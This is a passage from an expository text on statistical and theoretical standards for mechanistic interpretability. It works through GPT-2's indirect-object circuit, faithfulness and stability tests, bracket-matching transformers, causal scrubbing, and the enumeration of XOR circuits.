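Yu and Kumbier call the result a perturbation interval. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, it reflects the analyst's decisions as well as sampling variation. Rewolinski and Yu describe a class of Berkeley graduate students who each cleaned the same dataset on head injuries in children, with guidance from a clinician. The students handled missing and inconsistent entries very differently, and these choices caused about as much variation in the performance of the resulting predictive models as random resampling of each student's data did. If the two sources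 of variation are equal and independent, an interval that covers both should be √2 times as wide as one that covers only sampling, or about 41% wider.

An interpretability researcher could use the same procedure to measure the effect of ablating an attention head. Combining three prompt styles, two lists of names and two random samples of text would give twelve estimates to compare. Yu and Kumbier restrict their basic procedure to a single estimand, so a researcher who tries both zero and mean ablation should report a separate interval for each.

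A critic might object that an analyst can make any result look stable by trying only mild changes. Yu and Kumbier concede that the choice of changes is subjective, but argue that choosing a probability model in traditional statistics is subjective too. They ask analysts to publish their reasons so that others can dispute them.

Maleki and colleagues raise related concerns about mechanistic interpretability itself. They compare the search for a circuit to the familiar statistical problem of picking the few variables that matter from a very large number. Many current findings, they write, rest on small sets of examples or qualitative judgment, so researchers may have picked favorable cases or fitted an explanation to particular inputs. They want multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons, and an equivalent of "variance explained", the usual measure of fit in regression,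 to help judge whether an account of a circuit is complete.

They leave the details open, but one natural version compares the circuit with the full network prompt by prompt. If y_i is the full network's logit difference on prompt i, c_i is the circuit's, and ȳ is the average of the y_i, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − c_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)².

Suppose the full network gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four prompts. A circuit that gives 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 has an R² of 0.9. A circuit that gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 has the same average as the full network, so it would get a perfect score if only averages were compared, but its R² is −3, which is worse than guessing the average every time.

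Another common mistake is to treat related data points as independent. *Statistical Suggestions for Mech Interp Research and Beyond*, by a psychology and neuroscience postdoc who was working with Nanda, demonstrates this with a small language model, R1-Qwen-1.5B. The postdoc recorded one layer's activations at every token of the model's responses to 50 exam questions, which gave over 10,000 data points. A classifier trained on these activations identified which response a token came from more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

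That result is a problem for a researcher who trains a probe to detect whether the model is about to answer correctly. If tokens from the same response appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can score well by identifying the response and reproducing the label it had in training. Keeping all the tokens of a response in either the training data or the test data prevents this.

Statistical discipline matters most when researchers can search thousands of components and analyze each in dozens of ways, because they will find something striking whether or not it means anything. But statisticians are prone to attaching precise uncertainty to a description that nobody has justified. Yu and Kumbier complain that analysts often assume a probability distribution with little argument and then take the resulting conclusions about uncertainty "very seriously". Nanda adds that standard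 hypothesis testing can mislead researchers into thinking they can list every hypothesis, when the most likely answer is usually something they haven't thought of yet.

### Theorems with stated conditions

Signal-processing researchers often want to work out what a signal is made of. Suppose an instrument measures each signal as two numbers, and every signal is a combination of three dictionary items, P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8). A reading of (3, 4) could be 5 units of R, or 3 units of P plus 4 of Q. If only one item can be active at a time, it must be 5 units of R. Under that condition, every nonzero reading has at most one explanation, because no two items lie along the same line.

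A recovery guarantee is a theorem of this kind for realistic sizes. It typically shows that if the signal combines only a few dictionary items, the items do not overlap too much and the noise stays below some level, then a particular procedure will find the right items or come within a stated error of them. The claim about the procedure needs its own proof. Maleki and colleagues describe problems in which the data contain enough information to identify the answer, but every known fast algorithm fails unless the signal is much stronger.

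Such a guarantee is especially useful when nobody can look up the right answer, as is usually the case with the features of a large network. But relying on it without checking its conditions is risky. If two items can be active in the example above, the answer "5 units of R" may be wrong, and nobody could tell from the reading.

Learning theorists ask which solutions a network could represent and which ones training reaches. The tiny network a·b·x from the discussion of singular learning theory shows the difference. Suppose the right output is 6x. One solution is a = 2 and b = 3. Training starts from a = b = 0.1 and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Because the two weights start equal and play identical roles, they receive equal nudges and stay equal, so training never reaches 2 and 3. With small enough steps, both weights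 settle at √6, or about 2.45.

A theorem about training can explain why a mechanism appears, and it also applies to networks that nobody has trained yet. Such theorems are hard to prove for realistic transformers, and Maleki and colleagues note that the existing ones on in-context learning need strong simplifying assumptions. Learning theorists are tempted to assume that a network uses a mechanism because it could, or that a simplified network accurately represents a real one.

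### An example: "head 7 copies names"

Suppose a researcher gives a small language model with 144 attention heads the text "Maria met Daniel at the station. Later, Daniel phoned", and the model predicts "Maria" as the most likely next word. The researcher notices that head 7 attends to "Maria" from the last position and raises the logit of "Maria". After seeing the same pattern in a dozen similar prompts, the researcher claims that head 7 copies names. Researchers often make claims of this form.

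A mechanistic practitioner would first test more mundane explanations. The head might copy any capitalized word, or any word that appeared earlier, so the practitioner would try "Paris" and "the manager" in place of "Maria". The practitioner could also use the head's weights to help determine which logits it raises when it attends to each of hundreds of names and other words. Next, the practitioner would patch the head's output from a run in which Priya met Daniel into the Maria run, which should move the answer towards "Priya". Finally, the practitioner would predict the head's behavior on unfamiliar kinds of text. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads can do several unrelated jobs, so "head 7 copies names" could be true but incomplete.

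A statistician would ask how the researcher chose head 7. If all 144 heads were tested at the 5% level, about seven would pass by chance, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.00035. The statistician would also ask for a defined population of prompts, names held back for testing, evidence that the result holds under other reasonable choices, and perhaps a comparison with a random network.

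The number of independent prompts may be much smaller than it seems. Suppose the researcher builds 1,000 prompts by putting 50 pairs of names into each of 20 sentence templates. The head always helps the correct name in 11 templates and always hurts it in the other 9. A simple test that treats the prompts as independent compares 550 with 450 and gives a p-value of about 0.002. The same test on templates compares 11 with 9 and gives a p-value of about 0.8. The test on templates is the right one if the claim is meant to cover sentences in general.

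The signal-processing researcher would want to know what else the head's output might contain, since the part that looks like "Maria" might equally be a mixture of "female", "first person mentioned" and "capitalized word". Before trusting a method that identifies a name, this researcher would ask under what conditions it can distinguish a name from such a mixture, and would test it on artificial outputs with known components.

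A learning theorist would probably restate the claim without the head's number, because heads in the same layer are interchangeable and another training run could put the same behavior in head 3 instead of head 7. The theorist would define copying exactly, prove that an attention head can do it, and then ask whether training on text with repeated names produces such a head.

If all the checks succeed, the four would still put their names to different statements. The figures for the statistician are invented too.

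| | Statement they could accept | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic practitioner | In this model, head 7 copies the name it attends to, on text like the text tested. | Whether the head does other things elsewhere |
| Statistician | For prompts from this population, ablating head 7 lowers the logit difference by 0.8 on average, and by 0.5 to 1.1 across the reasonable analyses. | Whether copying is the reason |
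| Signal-processing researcher | If the head's output combines only a few dictionary items, with limited overlap and noise, the method correctly identifies the name. | Whether the output meets those conditions |
| Learning theorist | In a simplified transformer trained on text with repeated names, gradient descent produces a head that copies names. | Whether head 7 in this model arose that way |

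Either the practitioner's or the statistician's statement can be true while the other is false. If head 7 copies names but backup heads take over when it stops working, ablating it changes almost nothing. Conversely, the head might copy nothing and only make "Daniel" less likely because that name has already appeared twice. Ablating it would still lower the logit difference between "Maria" and "Daniel". The patch from the Priya run would show that the head is not copying, because "Daniel" appears twice in both runs and the answer would stay "Maria".

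## Case: circuits in GPT-2 put to hypothesis tests

### A circuit for finishing a sentence

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found real attention heads that do much the same thing as the made-up name-copying head. The heads are in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI.

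Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

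- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John" and look back at the first, which marks the name as repeated.
- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it.
- Induction heads use that information to detect the repetition by a second route.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the result to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
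- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.
- Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name mover heads take over if the name movers stop working.

The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly change the logits, then for heads that influence those, and so on. Their method, path patching, is a form of activation patching that changes what one head passes to another but leaves its other effects alone. They also used the weights to simulate a name mover head attending to a name. That name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

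The researchers expected the behavior to collapse when they knocked out all the name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again and found eight backup heads that had taken over the name movers' function.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on sentences that mention three different names. These averages preserve the grammar of the template but remove the information about which name appeared twice. The team left the MLPs running, so the claim covers only attention heads.

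F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's. Faithfulness is measured by the gap between them, which was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out a backup pathway, as in the OR-gate network. Completeness is meant to catch this. The researcher removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and checks that

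|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

stays small for every choice of K. There are far too many sets to try them all. Randomly chosen sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. Wang and colleagues then built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, and reached gaps of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the effect they were trying to explain. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what most of them had in common.

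Minimality requires every part of the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each part, the researchers looked for a set K of other parts such that, with K already removed, removing the part too changed the result noticeably. Every part passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The most informative comparison was with a simpler circuit that omitted the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, slightly better than the full circuit's. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Faithfulness scores therefore could not be used to distinguish the fuller explanation from one known to be missing parts.

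The circuit also led to a prediction that repeating "Mary" should cause more errors if the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

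### Null hypotheses for an ideal circuit

An 87% score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Shi and colleagues supplied comparisons for the IOI circuit and five others. They treated a circuit as a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

Two of the six circuits come from tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from ordinary programs, so the right answer is known. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. The other four come from trained models. Besides IOI, they are

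- a greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73;
- a docstring circuit in a four-layer model, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function;
- an induction circuit in a two-layer model, which continues repeated text, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

Three strict tests take an ideal circuit as the null hypothesis. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half the prompts. The null hypothesis is

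|P(the circuit scores higher than the model) − 1/2| < 0.1.

To test independence, the researcher knocks out the circuit and scores the remaining network on each prompt. If the circuit held everything relevant to the task, these scores would be unrelated to the full model's. Shi and colleagues measured the relationship with a statistic that can detect both curved and straight-line patterns, then shuffled the scores repeatedly to see how strong a relationship chance would produce.

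The minimality test requires edges that do not belong in the circuit, for comparison. Shi and colleagues made them by adding a random path to the circuit, then removed one of the new edges and recorded how much the score changed. They did this 10,000 times for each of the GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others. The null hypothesis for each edge in the original circuit is that removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does in over 90% of cases. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge after a Bonferroni correction, the circuit is not minimal.

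A circuit passes a test when the data do not reject the null hypothesis. The percentages below show how often each circuit outscored the full model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence reversal (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (p = 0.67) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Unclear |
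| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues report it inconsistently. In their main text, the circuit passes the minimality test, but in their appendix it fails, with fewer than half its edges standing out from irrelevant ones. The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by construction, since their output is identical to the full model's.

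Equivalence is an odd standard because it measures how often the circuit outscores the model but not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail badly, while one that scored 3 above on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest would pass. The IOI circuit's failure shows that it usually scores lower than the model, which its average score of 87% had already suggested. Failing independence is more damaging because it means that task-relevant information remains outside the circuit.

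Passing results also need careful interpretation, because a type II error, the failure to reject a false null hypothesis, would let a bad circuit through. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 30% of prompts, well outside the permitted range of 40% to 60%. With 20 prompts, the equivalence test rejects only if the circuit outscores the model on at most 3 or at least 17 of them, so it would miss the problem about 89% of the time. With 500 prompts, it would almost never miss it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study type II errors for equivalence or independence. The induction data include only 40 stretches of text, so the induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly for lack of data.

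Trials of generic drugs avoid this problem by reversing the burden of proof. Their null hypothesis is that the generic and the original drug differ, and the manufacturer needs enough data to reject it. In the circuit tests, even the Bonferroni correction favors the circuit, because it makes each unnecessary edge harder to detect.

### Competing against random circuits

Shi and colleagues also devised two more flexible tests, in which a circuit has to outperform random circuits. In these tests, the burden of proof does fall on the circuit. They built each random circuit by tracing random paths from input to output until it had a chosen number of edges.

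The sufficiency test asks whether the candidate is closer to the full model than a random circuit is. The null hypothesis is that it wins less than 90% of such contests. With 100 random circuits, the p-value for w wins is the probability of getting at least w if the true rate is exactly 90%:

p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100−k), summed over k from w to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k contests out of 100. For 95 wins this gives 0.058, and for 96 it gives 0.024. The candidate therefore needs at least 96 wins to reach the 5% level. A circuit that really beats 95% of random circuits would manage this only about 44% of the time, so a narrow failure means little.

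The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits that were 30% of the model's size.

The circuits' wins over random circuits are less surprising than they sound. If a task needs 20 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 90%, it will contain all 20 only about 12% of the time. Shi and colleagues made a related calculation for the real circuits. If a candidate contains everything the task needs, a random circuit should match it about as often as it includes the whole candidate. The results roughly fit this prediction, more closely for induction than for docstring. Random circuits are also a weak baseline for a circuit that researchers found by searching for components with large effects. Beating them shows that the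 search found something, but the simpler IOI circuit without the backup heads would probably beat them too.

The partial necessity test checks whether knocking out the candidate circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, knocking out the candidate did significantly more damage when the random circuits were drawn from edges outside it. When the random circuits could include edges from anywhere in the model, the difference was no longer significant for the docstring circuit.

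For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone under token-replacement patching, but not under zero ablation. Token-replacement patching takes the replacement activations from a prompt with the key words changed, so replacing every activation is equivalent to running the model on that prompt. For IOI, the changed prompt mentions neither Mary nor John, so the logit difference should be near zero. Replacing only some activations mixes the two prompts, which can move the output even further from the original answer, for instance by favoring "John". Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with token replacement.

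They also removed edges from the circuits one by one, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI score rose and fell during the removals, probably because the circuit contains heads that make the right answer less likely, so removing one can improve the score. The greater-than circuit was already a simplified version of the one its discoverers had proposed.

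### How the ablation changes the score

Shi and colleagues kept each circuit's original experimental setup, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied it in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. When they retested the IOI circuit under different procedures, some scores were above 100% or below zero.

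Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, and the median score was well over 100%. This is worrying because their procedure matches the original claim best. Using activations from individual prompts rather than averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position.

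The circuit's score depended even on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Their circuit's score is substantially higher with the other order.

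Scores also varied widely around the averages. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scored tens of thousands of percent. Percentages get this large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and such prompts are not hard to find. In the blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on about nine million IOI sentences, and it ranked the wrong name higher in 1.348% of them. When Lisa was the giver and Katie the recipient, the average logit difference was only 0.02.

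Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because changing the ablation changes the estimand. A circuit has to include the components that determine that a name should come next under zero ablation, but it only has to pick the right name under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with the compiled model that computes the proportion of x's. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The model needs this edge under zero ablation, but not when the replacement comes from another input. An earlier benchmark had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but tested search methods that used replacements from other inputs, so the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods found it perfectly.

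Other differences are harder to defend. Faithfulness rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average activations, a choice that should not affect the score. A score of 87% therefore needs a full description of how it was computed.

### Searching again with different data

All these tests start from a fixed circuit. Méloux and colleagues asked whether researchers would find the same circuit again if their data had been slightly different. Their *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* first appeared in 2025, and a later version came out at ICML 2026. They used an automated search that estimates each edge's effect from gradients and keeps the edges with the largest effects. The main experiment had four steps:

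1. Draw a new dataset from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap resample.
2. Run the whole search again on the new dataset.
3. Repeat until there are 100 circuits.
4. For every pair of circuits, divide the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This ratio is the Jaccard index.

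The average Jaccard index for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.67, the same as for two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges (16/24). Méloux and colleagues repeated the comparison with newly generated datasets and with reworded prompts, and included Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model.

| Model and task | Bootstrap resamples | Fresh datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
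| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index under bootstrap resampling exceeds 0.8. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small don't meet that standard, though the same search would comfortably exceed 0.8 on fresh datasets. This gap between the first two columns is puzzling, since a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing fresh data. Part of the reason may be that a resample contains only about 63% of the original prompts.

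Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of individual edges in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching each one. The standard deviation between prompts was often about half the average effect. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the average would be about 5% of the effect, so this variation alone need not make a circuit unreliable. The gradient-based estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the average, and a strict cutoff then turns small errors into missing or extra edges.

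The choice of settings could matter even more than the data. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, two versions of the search produced circuits with 10 and 28 edges. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, yet they shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). In GPT-2 small, however, 330 greater-than circuits found under varying settings all fell within a small region of the network, using just 464 of its 32,491 edges. The circuits still differed in which of those edges they included, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits.

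These results concern one family of automated searches, so they don't show that the 26 heads Wang and colleagues found by hand are unstable. Méloux and colleagues caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, because noise could also cause instability.

### What an imperfect circuit can establish

Practitioners can reply that an incomplete circuit may still be a real discovery. Wang and colleagues reported most of their circuit's shortcomings themselves. They compared their work to biologists' use of model organisms, in which detailed study of one species reveals things that hold for others. On this view, the important question is whether the parts they described appear elsewhere and behave as expected.

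Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found every class of head from the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, with some differences in detail. They also tested that model on a different task, naming the color of one object from a list of colored objects. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for IOI.

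GPT-2 medium named the right color only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colors, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI, suppressing the wrong options. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is stronger evidence than another faithfulness score on the original sentences, because the account of the circuit could easily have failed on an unrelated task.

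Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a fuller explanation, describing them as lowering the logit of a token that earlier parts of the model already predict. Once one head has done this, the next has less to suppress, so if a researcher removes the first, the second partly compensates. *Copy Suppression* also found such heads in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia family of models.

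Shi and colleagues' tests support a modest version of the practitioners' reply. The IOI circuit is far more faithful than random circuits, and its edges matter more than those outside it. But the failed independence test and the large completeness gaps rule out the claim that these 26 heads are all that GPT-2 small uses for the task.

The tests provide less evidence on whether the heads follow the crossing-out procedure. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) examined this with sentences that mention both names twice, where crossing out repeated names leaves no answer. GPT-2 small still favored the right name, with an average logit difference of 2.12. The isolated circuit scored 2.72, about 129% of the model's score. When the right name appeared three times, the circuit scored 259% of the model's score.

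Nainani and colleagues traced these scores to the ablation. Isolating the circuit removes every route into the heads that detect repetition except the one from the second mention of the giver's name. The circuit therefore suppresses the giver's name even when both names are repeated. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two names. When the researchers searched for new circuits on these sentences, they recovered all the original heads, and 92% and 85% of the new circuits' edges were also in the original.

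The heads still worked when the task conditions changed, but the crossing-out procedure did not. Shi and colleagues could not have detected this, because they tested the circuit on the original kind of sentence, in which only one name is repeated.

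## Case: bracket matching and logic gates, where many explanations fit

In GPT-2 small, it was hard to tell whether alternative circuits were equally good explanations or products of noise. With much smaller problems, researchers can prove which solutions exist or list them all, and they have found two kinds of ambiguity. Very different networks can solve the same task, so knowing the task isn't enough to know how a given network works. Many explanations can also fit a single network, even when researchers have all of its weights.

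### Many networks for one task

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a partner of the same type and the pairs nest properly, so "[()]" is balanced and "([)]" is not. Computer scientists call the set of balanced strings a Dyck language. The usual way to process such a string is with a stack, a list that gains an item at each opening bracket and loses its top item at the matching closing bracket. After "[()(", the stack holds "[" with "(" on top, so the only closing bracket that can come next is ")".

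A transformer that worked like this would attend from each position to the last unmatched opening bracket. Javid Ebrahimi and co-authors reported such stack-like attention in trained models in 2020, and a mathematical analysis a year later supported the idea. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether we should expect to find this pattern. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component at a time, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix.

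They studied two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. (Depth is the number of opening brackets still waiting for a partner.) Their main theorem concerns the second layer. Let s(x, q) be the raw attention score that the model gives to an earlier bracket x when it is working at bracket q. For a matching pair, with opening bracket o and closing bracket c, the balance condition is that

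s(o, q) − s(c, q)

has the same value for every closing bracket q. A model of this kind can predict perfectly at every length only if it meets the condition, provided that every bracket contributes something to the second layer's output. The condition is also sufficient if the first layer's outputs are suitably distinct and the MLP is large enough.

The proof uses the fact that a completed pair such as "()" has no effect on which brackets can come later. It borrows a trick from the theory of formal languages:

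1. Take the beginning of a string and insert β copies of a completed pair. The right prediction stays the same.
2. Suppose each pair adds some nonzero vector u to what the second attention layer collects. The total is then v + βu, where v comes from the other brackets.
3. The model rescales this total to a fixed length. As β grows, the result approaches u divided by its own length, and v stops mattering.
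4. But v contains the information about which opening bracket is still unmatched. The model will therefore fail on long enough strings unless u is zero.

For u to be zero, the two brackets in a pair must contribute vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel exactly. The attention scores determine each vector's weight, and the balance condition keeps the weights in the ratio needed for the vectors to cancel.

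Nothing in the condition requires the model to attend to the unmatched bracket. With uniform attention, every earlier bracket gets the same score, so the difference is always zero and the condition holds. Such a model can still do the task. Suppose an opening bracket adds a vector for its type and depth, and its partner subtracts the same vector. If S1 is the vector for a square bracket at depth 1 and R2 the one for a round bracket at depth 2, then "[()(" gives

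S1 + R2 − R2 + R2 = S1 + R2.

The completed pair has cancelled out, and the MLP can determine that the deepest unmatched bracket is round. A researcher who looked only at the attention pattern would see attention spread evenly over everything. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed this way, and those models were more than 99% accurate.

They also prove that a large enough transformer with random weights can be turned into a close approximation of any given smaller transformer by setting some of its weights to zero. For any single weight matrix in the large network, there are two ways of doing this that produce different functions but leave that matrix the same in both, so someone who inspected only that matrix could not tell the two resulting networks apart.

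### What training produced

These theorems show which solutions exist, but training might still favor the stack-like ones. Wen and colleagues therefore trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings shorter than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Their attention patterns were mostly not stack-like and changed with the learning rate, how the model represented depth and position, and the random starting weights.

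To measure the last effect, the researchers took models trained from 40 random starts and compared their attention patterns on one 16-bracket string by adding up the squared differences. The average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for those without it. Patterns generated at random differ by 2.85, so the trained models' patterns were not much more alike than random ones.

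The figure fell to 0.24 when Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth. They suggest that this restriction leaves much less freedom in training. Their main theorem also covers this restricted setting, so its long list of possible solutions is a poor guide to how much trained models vary. Changing the first layer still led to a different pattern, and most patterns were still not stack-like.

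The balance condition, which describes the whole computation, was informative where the attention pattern was not. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, ordinary models did much worse, and the ones that violated the condition most tended to do worst. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for any change in the model's predictions when completed pairs appeared at the start of the string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

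Wen and colleagues say that their results do not contradict research that seeks a circuit-level understanding of a particular model. Their results rule out inferring that a model uses a stack because its attention pattern looks like one, or inferring how one trained model works from another. A practitioner who traces how a single network combines its parts makes neither inference.

### Causal scrubbing of one bracket checker

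Redwood Research had carried out a study of that kind in 2022. Its transformer had three layers with two attention heads each, read up to 40 round brackets, and judged whether they were balanced. On randomly generated strings it was right 99.99% of the time. After taking the model apart by hand, the researchers concluded that it applies two tests:

- the count test, which checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets;
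- the horizon test, which reads from right to left and checks that the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones.

The string "())(" passes the count test but immediately fails the horizon test because its last bracket is an opening one. Reading from left to right would work equally well. The researchers thought this model read from right to left because it gives its answer at the start of the string, so a network with a different layout might read from left to right.

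One head in the first layer spreads its attention roughly evenly over its own position and all later ones. It adds one vector for opening brackets and a nearly opposite one for closing brackets, so its output encodes what proportion of the remaining brackets are opening ones. As in the uniform-attention model, the vectors distinguish the brackets, and the attention pattern would not show this. According to the hypothesis, MLPs use these proportions to compute two tests, then two later heads pass on the result of the count test and a third passes on the result of the horizon test.

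To check this account, the group developed causal scrubbing, which treats a hypothesis as a list of swaps that should do no harm. It works as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of intermediate results, and match each result to the part of the model that supposedly computes it.
2. Choose a reference string.
3. For each part that matters according to the hypothesis, choose a random string that has the same intermediate result as the reference string, and use the part's activation from that string.
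4. For the parts that supposedly don't matter, use activations from a random string.
5. Continue backwards through the model in the same way, as far as the hypothesis goes. A single run may combine pieces from many strings.
6. Compare the model's answer with the right answer for the reference string, and average the loss over many runs.

For example, "(())" and "())(" both contain two brackets of each kind, but only the first is balanced. If a head encodes only the result of the count test, we should be able to replace its output on the first string with its output on the second.

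The score compares the loss after scrubbing with 4.30, the loss when the model's answers are shuffled at random:

performance recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − original loss) / 4.30.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| A. Two heads report the count test and one reports the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B. Like A, but the two count heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
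| B, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| B, plus how the horizon head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| B, plus both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled answers) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The method is useful for confirming improvements like the one from A to B, where the researchers had a more accurate idea about two of the heads. But they could not have known from hypothesis A's 88% alone that anything was missing, because a wrong intermediate result can score well if it usually agrees with the right one.

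More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so their errors accumulate. The first explanation of the horizon head recovered only 77%, because it assumed the first-layer head ignores earlier brackets completely. Allowing for a little attention to them raised the score to 84%.

The 72% for the full account is hard to interpret. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the scrubbed model. Yet the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. Swapping activations leaves the model very confident, and this loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. One of the method's developers later admitted confusion about what the scores meant. The group's disappointing results with causal scrubbing, on this model and others,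 led it to abandon interpretability research a few months later.

### Many explanations for one network

Redwood improved a single explanation step by step and did not try to list the alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to make such a list possible. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

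Many practitioners find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues imitated this by trying every possible circuit, each time deleting the rest of the network. They found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly, then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Often several labels fit the same neuron. If a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are, then a cutoff at 0.25 makes it an OR gate and a cutoff at 0.75 makes it an AND gate. The circuits had 45,543 consistent sets of labels in total, an average of about 536 each.

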